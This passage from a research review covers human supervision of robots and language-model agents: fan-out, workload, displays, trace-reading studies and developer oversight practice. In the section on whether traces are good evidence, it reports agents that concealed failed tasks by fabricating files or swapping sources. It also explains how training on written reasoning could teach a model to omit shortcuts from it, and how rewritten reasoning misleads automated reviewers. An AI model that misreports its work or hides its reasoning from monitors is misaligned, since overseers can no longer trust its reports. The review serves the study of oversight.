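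Unnoticed needs caused the most delay, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interactions and 35 for queues. Typically, someone forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a danger area without redirecting it. Unnoticed needs accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% with the most automated version and by up to 67% with the others.

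Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. The researchers also counted a need as unnoticed when an aircraft had a problem and the person was doing nothing, even if that person was silently thinking about it. But the gap between 264 and 35 seconds is wide enough that unnoticed needs would probably remain the main problem.

### What observability changes

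Better observability mainly shortens the time before the officer notices a need. It can also shorten the interaction, since an officer who sees at once why the route agent has stopped doesn't have to investigate. But each extra line on the screen takes time to read, which lengthens the interaction. The table shows what these effects could be in the town, where neglect time is 60 seconds.

| Display | Waiting before the officer notices | Interaction, including reading | Fan-out |
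|---|---|---|---|
| Current display | 20 s | 20 s | 2.5 |
| Marks the agent that needs help and gives the reason in a few words | 5 s | 25 s | 3.0 |
| Marks the agent and gives its full reasoning | 5 s | 40 s | 2.3 |

The formula gives equal weight to a second of reading and a second of not noticing. In practice, the reading may limit supervision more, because an officer who hasn't noticed the route agent's request can help another agent in the meantime, which isn't possible while reading. Long reading times aren't inevitable, though. In several of the transparency experiments, people decided faster with the fuller display.

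Observability can also affect how long the officer is willing to leave an agent alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage by itself with how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and a person's wrong estimate keeps the team below that limit.

The older formulas illustrate how misjudging the route agent lowers fan-out. If the agent can run for 120 seconds and the officer checks it that often, fan-out is 120 / 20 + 1 = 7. If the officer underestimates the agent and checks it every 40 seconds, the extra checks waste the officer's time and fan-out falls to 40 / 20 + 1 = 3. If the officer overestimates it and leaves it alone for 200 seconds, it performs badly because it spends the last 80 waiting for help, and fan-out falls to 120 / (20 + 80) + 1 = 2.2.

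In the study by Perkins and colleagues, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same result from a test in a more uncertain simulated setting. If these results are right, a designer could raise fan-out without improving the agent, for example by showing a countdown to when it will next need help.

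### Assumptions that fail in practice

The basic formula assumes that the agents are alike and that their needs are independent and spread evenly over time, but none of these assumptions holds for the convoy.

Differences between agents are the easiest to handle. Each agent takes up a share of the officer's time equal to its interaction time divided by its whole cycle, and the shares can be added. Suppose the sensor agent needs 10 seconds in every 200 (5%), the threat agent 20 in every 100 (20%), the route agent 30 in every 150 (20%) and the action agent 20 in every 60 (33%). Together they keep the officer busy 78% of the time.

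Dependence between agents is harder to allow for. If the sensor agent loses its live view, the threat ranking, the route and the final proposal all become doubtful at once. The officer then has four agents to attend to because of a single fault, and must deal with the sensor agent first or the other three will keep using bad data.

Agents wait longer for help when their requests arrive in bursts, even if the total amount of work is the same. If a supervisor takes 20 seconds to handle each request, seven agents that ask 20 seconds apart never wait. If all seven ask at once, the last one waits 120 seconds and the average wait is 60 seconds.

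These differences help explain why published limits vary so much. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. A review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, traces the figure of 12 to cruise missiles that flew and navigated by themselves. For uncrewed combat aircraft, where people had more to do and events came faster, the estimate was five. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues doubted that such numbers could be compared, because the studies defined "control" differently and automated different amounts of the work. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, argue that researchers should now focus less on how many agents a person can manage and more on how people and agents can work together.

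### Busy time

A supervisor at the limit set by the basic formula is busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. With 120 seconds of neglect and 20 of interaction, each agent takes 14% of the officer's time, so four agents take 57% and five take 71%. By this rule the officer should have four agents, or five at most, even though the formula allows seven. The mixed set of four takes 78% of the officer's time, which is above the 70% threshold.

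Queueing theory gives one reason why performance gets worse well before a person is busy 100% of the time. Suppose requests arrive at random from a large fleet and each takes *S* seconds to answer. If the person is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait before they start on a request is *uS* / [2(1 − *u*)] seconds. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the average wait is 10 seconds when the person is busy 50% of the time, 23 seconds at 70% and 90 seconds at 90%.

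That calculation assumes a person who always turns to the next request immediately, but people notice requests more slowly when they are busy. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) had 74 people supervise a mixed team of simulated vehicles. The busier people were, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in attention. Adding this link to a computer model of the task made its predictions for other team structures more accurate. A realistic estimate of fan-out therefore has to include waiting time that rises with workload.

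Too little work can also be a problem. Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness can fall when people are bored, so a supervisor with one very reliable agent may be slow to notice its rare requests.

### Less time for each decision

In the formula, interaction time is a fixed property of the task, but people can shorten it by checking less. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested the effect of time pressure by giving participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide in the same kind of vehicle-choice task as in the earlier transparency experiments.

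With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. A more transparent display improved accuracy overall, and people trusted the aid more and found it more usable, but the display did not reduce the effects of time pressure. As a hypothetical example, suppose people with the plain display got 80% of decisions right in 25 seconds and 70% in 12. A more transparent display might raise these figures to 88% and 78%, but accuracy would still be ten percentage points lower with the shorter time.

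For the convoy, fan-out can therefore increase while supervision gets worse. With a neglect time of 120 seconds, an officer who spends 25 seconds on each proposal has a fan-out of 5.8, and one who spends 12 seconds has a fan-out of 11. By this measure, the second officer can handle almost twice as many agents, but probably approves more bad proposals. Anyone who quotes a fan-out should also give the error rate at which it was measured.

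Participants in this experiment had one decision to make at a time and no other agents waiting. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research on the effects of time pressure more generally. People under stress use less of the available information, consider fewer alternatives and hold on to their first choice. Experienced people often have rules of thumb that still work well in these conditions. A hurried officer may not reach the fourth line of an explanation, so moving some of the reading to before the mission would help.

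Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system had about 15 seconds to veto its choice of target during the Iraq war. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training, so more time alone might not have saved the aircraft.

### Helping the supervisor choose where to look

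If the officer can't attend to everything, software can help them decide what to attend to next. It can alert them when an agent needs help, sort requests into a queue, or recommend a task.

The order of a queue can matter as much as its length. Suppose three agents request help at almost the same moment, and each request takes 20 seconds to handle. The sensor agent asks first and needs an answer within 90 seconds, the route agent needs one within 60, and the threat agent, which asks last, needs one within 25. If the officer takes the requests in order of arrival, the threat agent gets its answer after 60 seconds, 35 seconds too late. If the software sorts them by deadline, all three agents get their answers in time. But the software has to estimate the deadlines, and a wrong estimate could put an urgent request at the bottom of the list.

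In the 2000s, researchers tried more ambitious aids, including R-CAST, a type of software agent that matched the current situation to stored examples of past ones, as experienced commanders often do. Fan, McNeese and colleagues compared ten two-person teams with ten teams that each had one person and two R-CAST agents in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*. Nearly all the participants were officer cadets. Each team dealt with bombs, crowds and insurgents in a simulated city. In the two-person teams, one person processed intelligence reports and the other decided which threat to handle and which troops to send. In the mixed teams, one agent processed the reports and the other recommended priorities and troops to the person.

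New reports arrived every 15, 10 or 5 seconds. As the interval shortened from 15 to 5 seconds, the performance index fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for the all-human teams and from 5.7 to 2.8 for the mixed teams. The agents improved performance at every pace but didn't prevent the decline, much like the transparent display in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment.

The number of active threats had a greater effect on how useful the agents were. The table averages the results over the three speeds. The missed-attention rate comes from a side task in which the person had to mark important buildings near each threat.

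| Active threats | Performance, two people | Performance, one person and agents | Missed attention, two people | Missed attention, one person and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 48% | 31% |
| 9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 61% | 26% |
| 12 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 54% | 38% |

The mixed teams' lead in performance over the all-human teams shrank from 1.3 points with six threats to 0.3 with twelve. When the number of threats rose from nine to twelve, the mixed teams missed more buildings than before, while the all-human teams missed fewer than before. Even at their worst, the mixed teams still missed fewer buildings than the all-human teams did. Fan and colleagues suspect that people relied too much on the agents when they were busiest. The agents based their advice on reports that could be several seconds old, and the participants did not know that the agents ignored this delay. A person watching the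 map could have seen that a crowd had moved on. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, let software choose the supervisor's next task. They first had 16 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a building. People scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside after eight minutes. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, people could have left two outside and done as well as with six, but only three did. The rest tended to send in too many and then rush to get them out in the last minute.

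The researchers used these data to build a simulation of the task and searched for the best order of priorities in each minute. The simulation predicted that people with eight robots would gain nearly three points by following that order. Twelve new participants then tried three versions of the display. In the first, they chose the next robot themselves. In the second, they also chose, but the display highlighted the recommended robots. In the third, they pressed "Next" and the computer picked the robot.

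The predicted gain did not appear, and scores did not differ significantly between the versions. One reason was that people took 1.6 seconds longer over each robot when the computer picked it than when they chose it themselves, because they had to find out what it needed. People who choose a robot already have some idea of this. The simulation had assumed that changing the order of tasks would not change how long they took. Its predictions were also easily affected by changes in equipment. A computer upgrade between the two studies made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one common task from 20 seconds to 15 and made the predictions inaccurate until the researchers corrected for it.

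Automatic selection lowered people's ratings of their workload, but eight of the twelve liked it least, and many were frustrated that they couldn't pick a robot themselves. Eight liked the highlighted recommendations best. They followed these only about 60% of the time, and their choices matched the model's about 50% of the time when they saw no recommendations, but several said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they would have missed. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide attention and not dictate it. With twelve people, the study could have been too small to detect a modest difference in scores, so the case for guidance rests more on people's preferences and their freedom to ignore a bad recommendation than on better results.

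Recommendations can also take up the attention they are meant to save. One display that Cummings and Mitchell tested highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested schedule changes. People using it spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of what the aircraft were doing, and long queues built up late in the harder session. Accepting a suggestion sometimes created a new conflict to fix. An officer with a similar tool might be too busy adjusting the convoy's timetable to notice the truck reaching the junction.

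Simple warnings have a related drawback. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) asked people without special training to keep three or six simulated robots on their planned paths. A robot that strayed was always visible on the map, and in half the conditions a warning appeared in a list at the side. People tended to fixate on the warnings when they had them. This is useful as long as the software detects every problem, but a robot that fails without triggering a warning may get less attention than it would with no warnings.

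In the experiment, a robot went off course every five seconds, whether there were three robots or six, because the researchers wanted to keep problems from piling up. The six-robot condition therefore tested whether people could watch more places at once, but not whether they could cope with more failures. The experiment also doesn't show how warnings work when several robots fail at about the same time.

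### Remote supervision of vehicle fleets

Operators of driverless cars face these problems on public roads. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor three, five, seven and nine simulated cars, spending 15 minutes with each number of cars. The cars stopped from time to time, and participants had to decide which were stuck and pass those on to another operator. For each car, they saw video from the front, a timer that ran while the car was stationary, and a short message such as "Stopped In Congestion". The video's border turned amber once the car had been stationary for ten seconds, and red if the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

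In one event near the end of each session, the researchers removed the amber alert. They expected people to miss more cars that needed help, but people intervened more often, both when the car seemed stuck and when it was only waiting for something ordinary, such as a passenger getting in. The alert had therefore been reducing both useful and unnecessary interventions.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel a strong urge to act when a car is stationary, and that an alert reassures them that the car "knows" it has stopped. Another explanation is that the display contradicted itself. Participants had learned that a green border meant a moving car, but without the alert the border apparently stayed green while the timer and the video showed that the car was stationary. Calling for help was sensible if the car seemed not to have detected its own stop. The experiment can't separate these explanations.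 Each participant also saw only four events without the alert, always at the end of a session.

The text messages had a stronger effect than the colours. People helped 92% of the time when a car requested help, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Over half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. The message did not change during that time, and one participant described becoming increasingly convinced that the car had broken down. A short update such as "passenger loading luggage" might have prevented many of these interventions. Following the messages this closely would be a weakness if a car were wrong about its own condition, as the Waymo car's remote assistant was wrong about the school bus.

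Waymo's ratio of one assistant to 43 cars is much higher than any in these experiments, but its assistants only answer questions. If each answer took 20 seconds, a fan-out of 43 would require each car to drive for 14 minutes between questions. Keeping the assistant busy less than 70% of the time would require about 20 minutes. Those intervals seem achievable for a capable car on an ordinary day.

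If all 43 cars requested help at once, as could happen in an event like the San Francisco blackout, the last would wait 14 minutes for an answer. Sharing one queue can reduce delays when requests happen to arrive close together, because whichever assistant is free takes the next one. It helps much less in a blackout, when no assistant is free.

A remote centre could handle such a burst by letting an assistant give one instruction to a whole group of cars. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that commanding agents in groups is necessary for very large teams but reduces how well the person can observe and direct each agent. An assistant who told every car at a dark traffic light to treat the junction as a four-way stop would clear the queue in seconds, but would also approve dozens of junctions without looking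 at them, including any where a police officer was directing traffic.

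## Following the work of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text and generates more of it) can leave its supervisor many pages about a single job, whereas a robotaxi sends its remote assistant one short question at a time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step with a tool such as a web browser, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. This loop lets the agent change its approach halfway through a job. It also means that nobody has a complete list of the agent's possible states, so the formal test for displays can cover only part of its behaviour.

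### What the supervisor sees

An agent's trace is the human-readable record of its steps, messages and stated reasons. Most traces combine several of these.

| Part of the trace | What it contains | What a reader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Steps it later skipped or changed |
| Tool calls and results | Each search, click, command or file change, and what came back | Which of several hundred entries mattered |
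| Messages between agents | Requests and answers, often in ordinary language | The evidence behind an answer |
| Stated reasons | The model's written account of why it took a step | Influences it did not write down |
| Screenshots | The screen at certain moments | Anything further down the page or between two pictures |
| Summary | The result and a short account of the work | Assumptions and failed searches |

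The software around the model can record tool calls automatically, but the model writes the plan, the reasons and usually the summary. A supervisor who reads only the summary therefore relies on the agent's own account of its work.

### One run from instruction to result

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people a task that shows how an agent can make errors. A family with two adults and two children, aged five and two, plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent has to find out how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Several of the possible errors below occurred in the study, but the prices are invented.

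| Step | What the trace shows | Error that can enter unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The family's question | It does not mention that they live in Washington State, where residents pay less |
| Plan | Find day prices, find pass prices, compare | The plan looks sensible but has no step for checking residency |
| Search | A screenshot of the ticket page | Prices differ from day to day, and the page shows one day |
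| Reading the page | Adult $40, older child $30, younger child free | The agent could not find the child's price and estimated it |
| Calculation | 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440, less $300 for passes | The sum is right but the inputs are wrong |
| Summary | "You will save $140" | The estimate and the assumption about residency have disappeared |

If the child's ticket really costs $25 and the adults qualify for resident tickets at $32, the day tickets come to 4 × (32 + 32 + 25) = $356 and the family saves only $56. A person who checks the sum will find it correct and may check nothing else.

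In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs in which agents searched for information and wrote an answer. Experts marked the parts of each run where a mistaken or unsupported judgement affected the path to the answer. They found at least one such judgement in 67.7% of the runs, and in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer. Often the agent accepted a claim on weak evidence and treated it as an established fact in later steps. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the rates for current models may be lower.

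Seven experts each spent over 300 hours finding these errors, which comes to at least 45 minutes of expert time per run. Wang and colleagues also built an auditing program that lists each claim an agent makes, checks the evidence for it and traces where the agent uses it later. With the best model they tried, the program correctly located the first error in 24% of 1,000 runs that all contained errors. With the same model simply reading the trace, the figure was 11%. Software can therefore help a reviewer decide where to look, but a reviewer who checked only the places it marked would often start too late in the run.

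### Three studies of people checking traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested how well people find such errors. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser on a person's behalf.

In the first study, people worked with the agent on three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, participants and the agent together got 16 of 31 wrong. On the aquarium task, they got 10 of 12 wrong. In six of these runs the agent had estimated the child's price. Only three of the six participants noticed, and even they did not reach the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

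The second study tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary justified the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made.

| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
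|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each design had its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. In the aquarium example, a flowchart would show that the agent looked up two prices and compared them, which is what most people would do. The specification would show that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington.

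For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, giving an overview with links to the details. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unclear, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the original one. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong.

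The researchers reported the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the original interface and 230 with the new one. The difference was 41.2 seconds before rounding, and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds. Dividing −41.2 by 61.7 gives −0.67, and the correction for the small sample brings it to −0.65.

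| Measure | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time runs from a very large saving to a slight loss, and the one for accuracy runs from a useful improvement to a moderate decline. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. The calculations also treat verdicts from the same person as if they came from different people, which could make the intervals too narrow or too wide.

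The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small improvement in accuracy came entirely from right answers. People accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the original interface and all 24 with the new one. The earlier experiments where people chose between two vehicles also found this gain in hits with no gain in correct rejections.

The ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so the screen showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Many participants had time to redo the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. People with less time would depend more on the ticks.

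### How developers check agents at work

Software developers were among the first people to supervise language-model agents every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used agents for work at least once a week.

Users did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or listed actions that the agent must never take, such as deleting certain files. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent alone, because it made a technical decision in one part of a project and contradicted it hours later.

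The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they did, they mostly skimmed or relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again.

The developers did most of their checking at the end, and it was hard because they had not written the code. If they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. With two rounds of corrections, a 20-minute review could therefore take an hour. In fan-out terms, each round adds to the interaction time and reduces the number of agents one person can supervise.

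The developers saved time with four shortcuts:

- They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

Each shortcut is sensible up to a point. Tests are quicker to read than code, and they check what the code does rather than what the agent reports about it. But they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and the agent sometimes writes the tests too. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is riskier, because reviewers are least likely to notice mistakes there. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

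Another developer, by contrast, read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on, and several were stricter with established products than with prototypes. The interviews show what experienced people say they do, but not how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. Skipping live monitoring carries little risk when a run is short, but it is riskier when an agent runs for hours or days, because an early mistake can affect all the later work.

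### Steering an agent during a run

A finished trace makes an agent more observable, but directability requires controls that work while the agent is running. In Magentic-UI, a person can edit the plan before the agent starts. While it runs, they can take over the browser, send a message, and approve or refuse an action that the agent could not undo, such as a payment.

In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people liked having these controls but found gaps in them. When the agent asked for approval, some wanted to be able to suggest an alternative as well as accept or refuse. Others wanted to go back to the step with the error, change it and continue from there. A correction also helps only if the agent can act on it. Two people learned that the agent had assumed they were not Washington residents and asked it for resident prices, but it failed to provide them.

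In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built an interface for supervising several long-running agents at once. The agents appear as workers at desks in a cartoon office. The person can open a desk to see that agent's activity as a list of events, a timeline of how long each part took, the commands it ran, or the technical log. They can also interrupt the agent with a message, rewrite its task, or hand the job to a more capable model partway through.

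Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about finished runs, such as where the time had gone or which files the agent had produced. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One person's very low score with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The questions also indicated where in the interface to look, so the study measured how quickly people could find a known item, which is easier than noticing an error that nobody has mentioned.

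AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a second language model that breaks the task into requirements, looks for evidence that the agent has met them, and sends the agent back to work if it has not. In a test with 50 runs for each of four small models, the agent had to produce 15 files from invented patient records. One check by the manager raised the average completion rate from 44% to 78% for the model that gained most, and from 92% to 98% for the strongest. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so the result shows that the manager can catch missing files but not whether it can catch errors in them.

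Zhao and colleagues did not test people steering live agents, and they name this as a priority for future work. Supervision depends on whether a person can notice a problem in one of several running agents and correct it in time, without the other agents' work getting worse. Neither Zhao and colleagues' quiz nor the studies of finished Magentic-UI runs can show this.

### Errors that arise between agents

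A supervisor of several agents can read every trace, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still miss a conflict between them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system in which a coordinating agent divides a campaign plan among three others, which work out supply, propose strikes and plan surveillance. The coordinating agent then merges their results into options for a commander. Each plan may be valid on its own, but the three may assume different timings and positions for the same forces. The table adds invented times to the paper's scenario.

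| Plan | Why it works by itself | What it assumes about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Trucks can get fuel to the forward airfield by 06:00 | Aircraft take off after 06:00 |
| Strike | Aircraft from that airfield can reach the target at 05:00, before it moves | The airfield already has fuel |
| Surveillance | A drone can watch the target from 07:00 | The strike happens after 07:00 |

Together, the plans send out aircraft without fuel to hit a target that nobody is watching. The three logs contain all the facts, but a reader has to compare them to see the conflict. If the coordinating agent turns the plans into one fluent paragraph and drops the times, the commander can't find the conflict there either. Staff officers would probably have noticed it when they discussed their plans. Richard and colleagues point out that the coordinating agent takes over these conversations, and the checking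 that went with them is lost.

A display could list the assumptions that the plans have in common, such as take-off time and fuel on hand, and mark any for which the plans use different values. The specification in the Microsoft studies did something similar for one agent. But the coordinating agent might overlook the same assumption when making the list, so a separate program would have to compare the times and quantities. This is straightforward if the agents exchange figures in fixed fields, but much harder if they exchange paragraphs.

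An error can also seem more credible as agents pass it on. Suppose the convoy's sensor agent reports "possible fuel tanker, poor view". The threat agent ranks "fuel tanker" first, the route agent avoids "the tanker at the junction", and the action agent recommends turning off because of "a confirmed threat". The officer sees four agents agree, but all four rely on one blurred picture. According to Richard and colleagues, whether such an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. A simple precaution is to keep the original wording and source attached to the claim at every step, so the final proposal would still include the words "possible" and "poor view".

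Agreement between agents is better evidence that an answer is right when the agents have worked separately. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same task to two different agents and was more confident when their answers matched. That confidence is reasonable if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two agents that read the same misleading web page can easily agree on the wrong answer.

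Organisational boundaries make the record harder to assemble. Reid and colleagues warn that when the agents of several organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. In a military coalition, for example, each country's system might pass on a short summary and keep its log secret. The command-and-control scenarios illustrate how such failures could happen, but Richard and colleagues did not test them, and it is unknown how often the failures would happen in a real headquarters.

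### Whether the trace is good evidence

So far, the main problem has been that people overlook what is in a trace, but a trace can also be wrong. In the first Microsoft study, one person added side dishes to a pizza order, and the log listed three items in the basket. The person believed the log, but the browser showed only two items. Checking the log more carefully would not have helped, because the error was in the log.

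The model's stated reasons need even more caution, because they are generated text and may not describe what led to its action. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded just as confident when it was wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents that could not complete a task concealed the failure, for example by making up a file or substituting another source for one they couldn't open.

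Training could make this problem worse. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model can then avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the reasoning.

In such a case, the trace would mention fewer shortcuts even if the model took as many as before. A supervisor who judged the model by its written reasoning would wrongly conclude that it had improved. Written reasoning is most useful as evidence when nobody has trained the model to make it look good.

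Automated reviewers can be misled in the same way. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which language models judged agents' traces, and rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90%. This is a particular concern in war, where an opponent may be able to influence what the agents read and write.

Traces are still useful. Tool calls recorded by the surrounding software are harder for the model to distort than its own account, and a supervisor can get better evidence by checking the result directly, for example by looking in the basket, opening the file or calling the driver. The model's stated reasons can also help a supervisor decide what to check. If the route agent writes that it assumed a bridge was open, the officer knows to check the bridge, but can't conclude from the lack of such a note that the agent made no assumption.

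### Whether people can stay in the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents become harder to oversee effectively as people use them more. A user has to pursue a goal, follow a long, fast-moving trace, judge each request for approval and foresee the consequences. People cope by approving quickly. As they hand over more of the work, they also get less practice and become worse at spotting mistakes, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents.

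People's approvals may also create a feedback loop, because developers often use them to train or evaluate agents. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simple plans. As with the misapplied penalty, training would then reward how the work looks.

The interviews and the Microsoft studies show that people take shortcuts and miss errors. The evidence that supervising agents reduces a person's skill is less direct. It comes from self-reports, research on other uses of automation and AI, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Direct evidence would require a study that followed the same supervisors for months and measured how many errors they caught. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test it.

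They answer three objections. People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and its abilities change quickly. Better explanations may help, but people often don't read them closely, and an explanation can persuade someone to accept a mistake. Better-trained models may need less supervision, but training that relies on approvals from inattentive people could reward the wrong behaviour. The last reply is weaker if developers can measure good behaviour without relying on those approvals.

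Their proposals aim to make people think at the right moments. A supervisor could record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't shape it. The agent could complete a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the person makes one considered decision instead of twenty quick ones. Software could check whatever doesn't require judgement. The organisation could assign reviewers who gain nothing from approval and limit how long they work without a break.

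These measures have drawbacks. A planner with an afternoon has time to record a decision first, but the convoy officer with less than a minute does not. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, and that monitoring how long reviewers take and how often they disagree is a form of workplace surveillance. They collect ideas backed by varying amounts of earlier research, but do not test them together on people supervising agents.

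To check whether the other proposals work, an organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches, provided that somebody removes the missed ones before they do harm. The third Microsoft study was in effect such a test. Reviewers missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, which nobody could have inferred from their rising confidence.

Some oversight problems lie outside the interface. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's conversations with 159 students over three months. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then added a filter that let tutors focus on certain conversations, which made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples,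 which gave them a sense of working together. But the tutors were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. The project used it to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to assess the feedback's quality first. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can compensate when what reviewers report is not connected to what the system does.

An interface also can't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks. The developer who was new to the programming language could see every line of code but had little basis for judging it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do the work without the agent and practise recognising the kinds of error it makes.

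## Training in place of missing observability

People who already know how an agent behaves need to read less about it during a mission. Christopher Miller, who objected that the SAT model does not specify when information should arrive, has based a proposal on this idea. Organisations often adopt automation because people are too busy to do all the work. A supervisor who has to read about an agent's state, reasons and forecasts while it works uses the attention that the agent was meant to save. Sometimes nobody can send the information, for example when an opponent jams the radio.

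Miller proposes displaced transparency, which means giving people information about an agent before or after a mission instead of during it. Planners can decide what the agent should achieve and how before the mission starts. The supervisor can often wait until the debrief to learn why the agent made a particular choice, and that explanation can still improve the supervisor's expectations for the next mission.

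He bases this on an account by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, in which people seek an explanation when an agent does something that doesn't fit their own model of the task, and the explanation brings their model and the agent's closer together. However, people also don't ask when they wrongly assume that the models match. The convoy officer who believes that the route agent avoids weak bridges has no reason to ask about bridges. A planning session that included a route with a weak bridge could expose the mistake even if the officer didn't ask.

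### What a supervisor can infer from a shared plan

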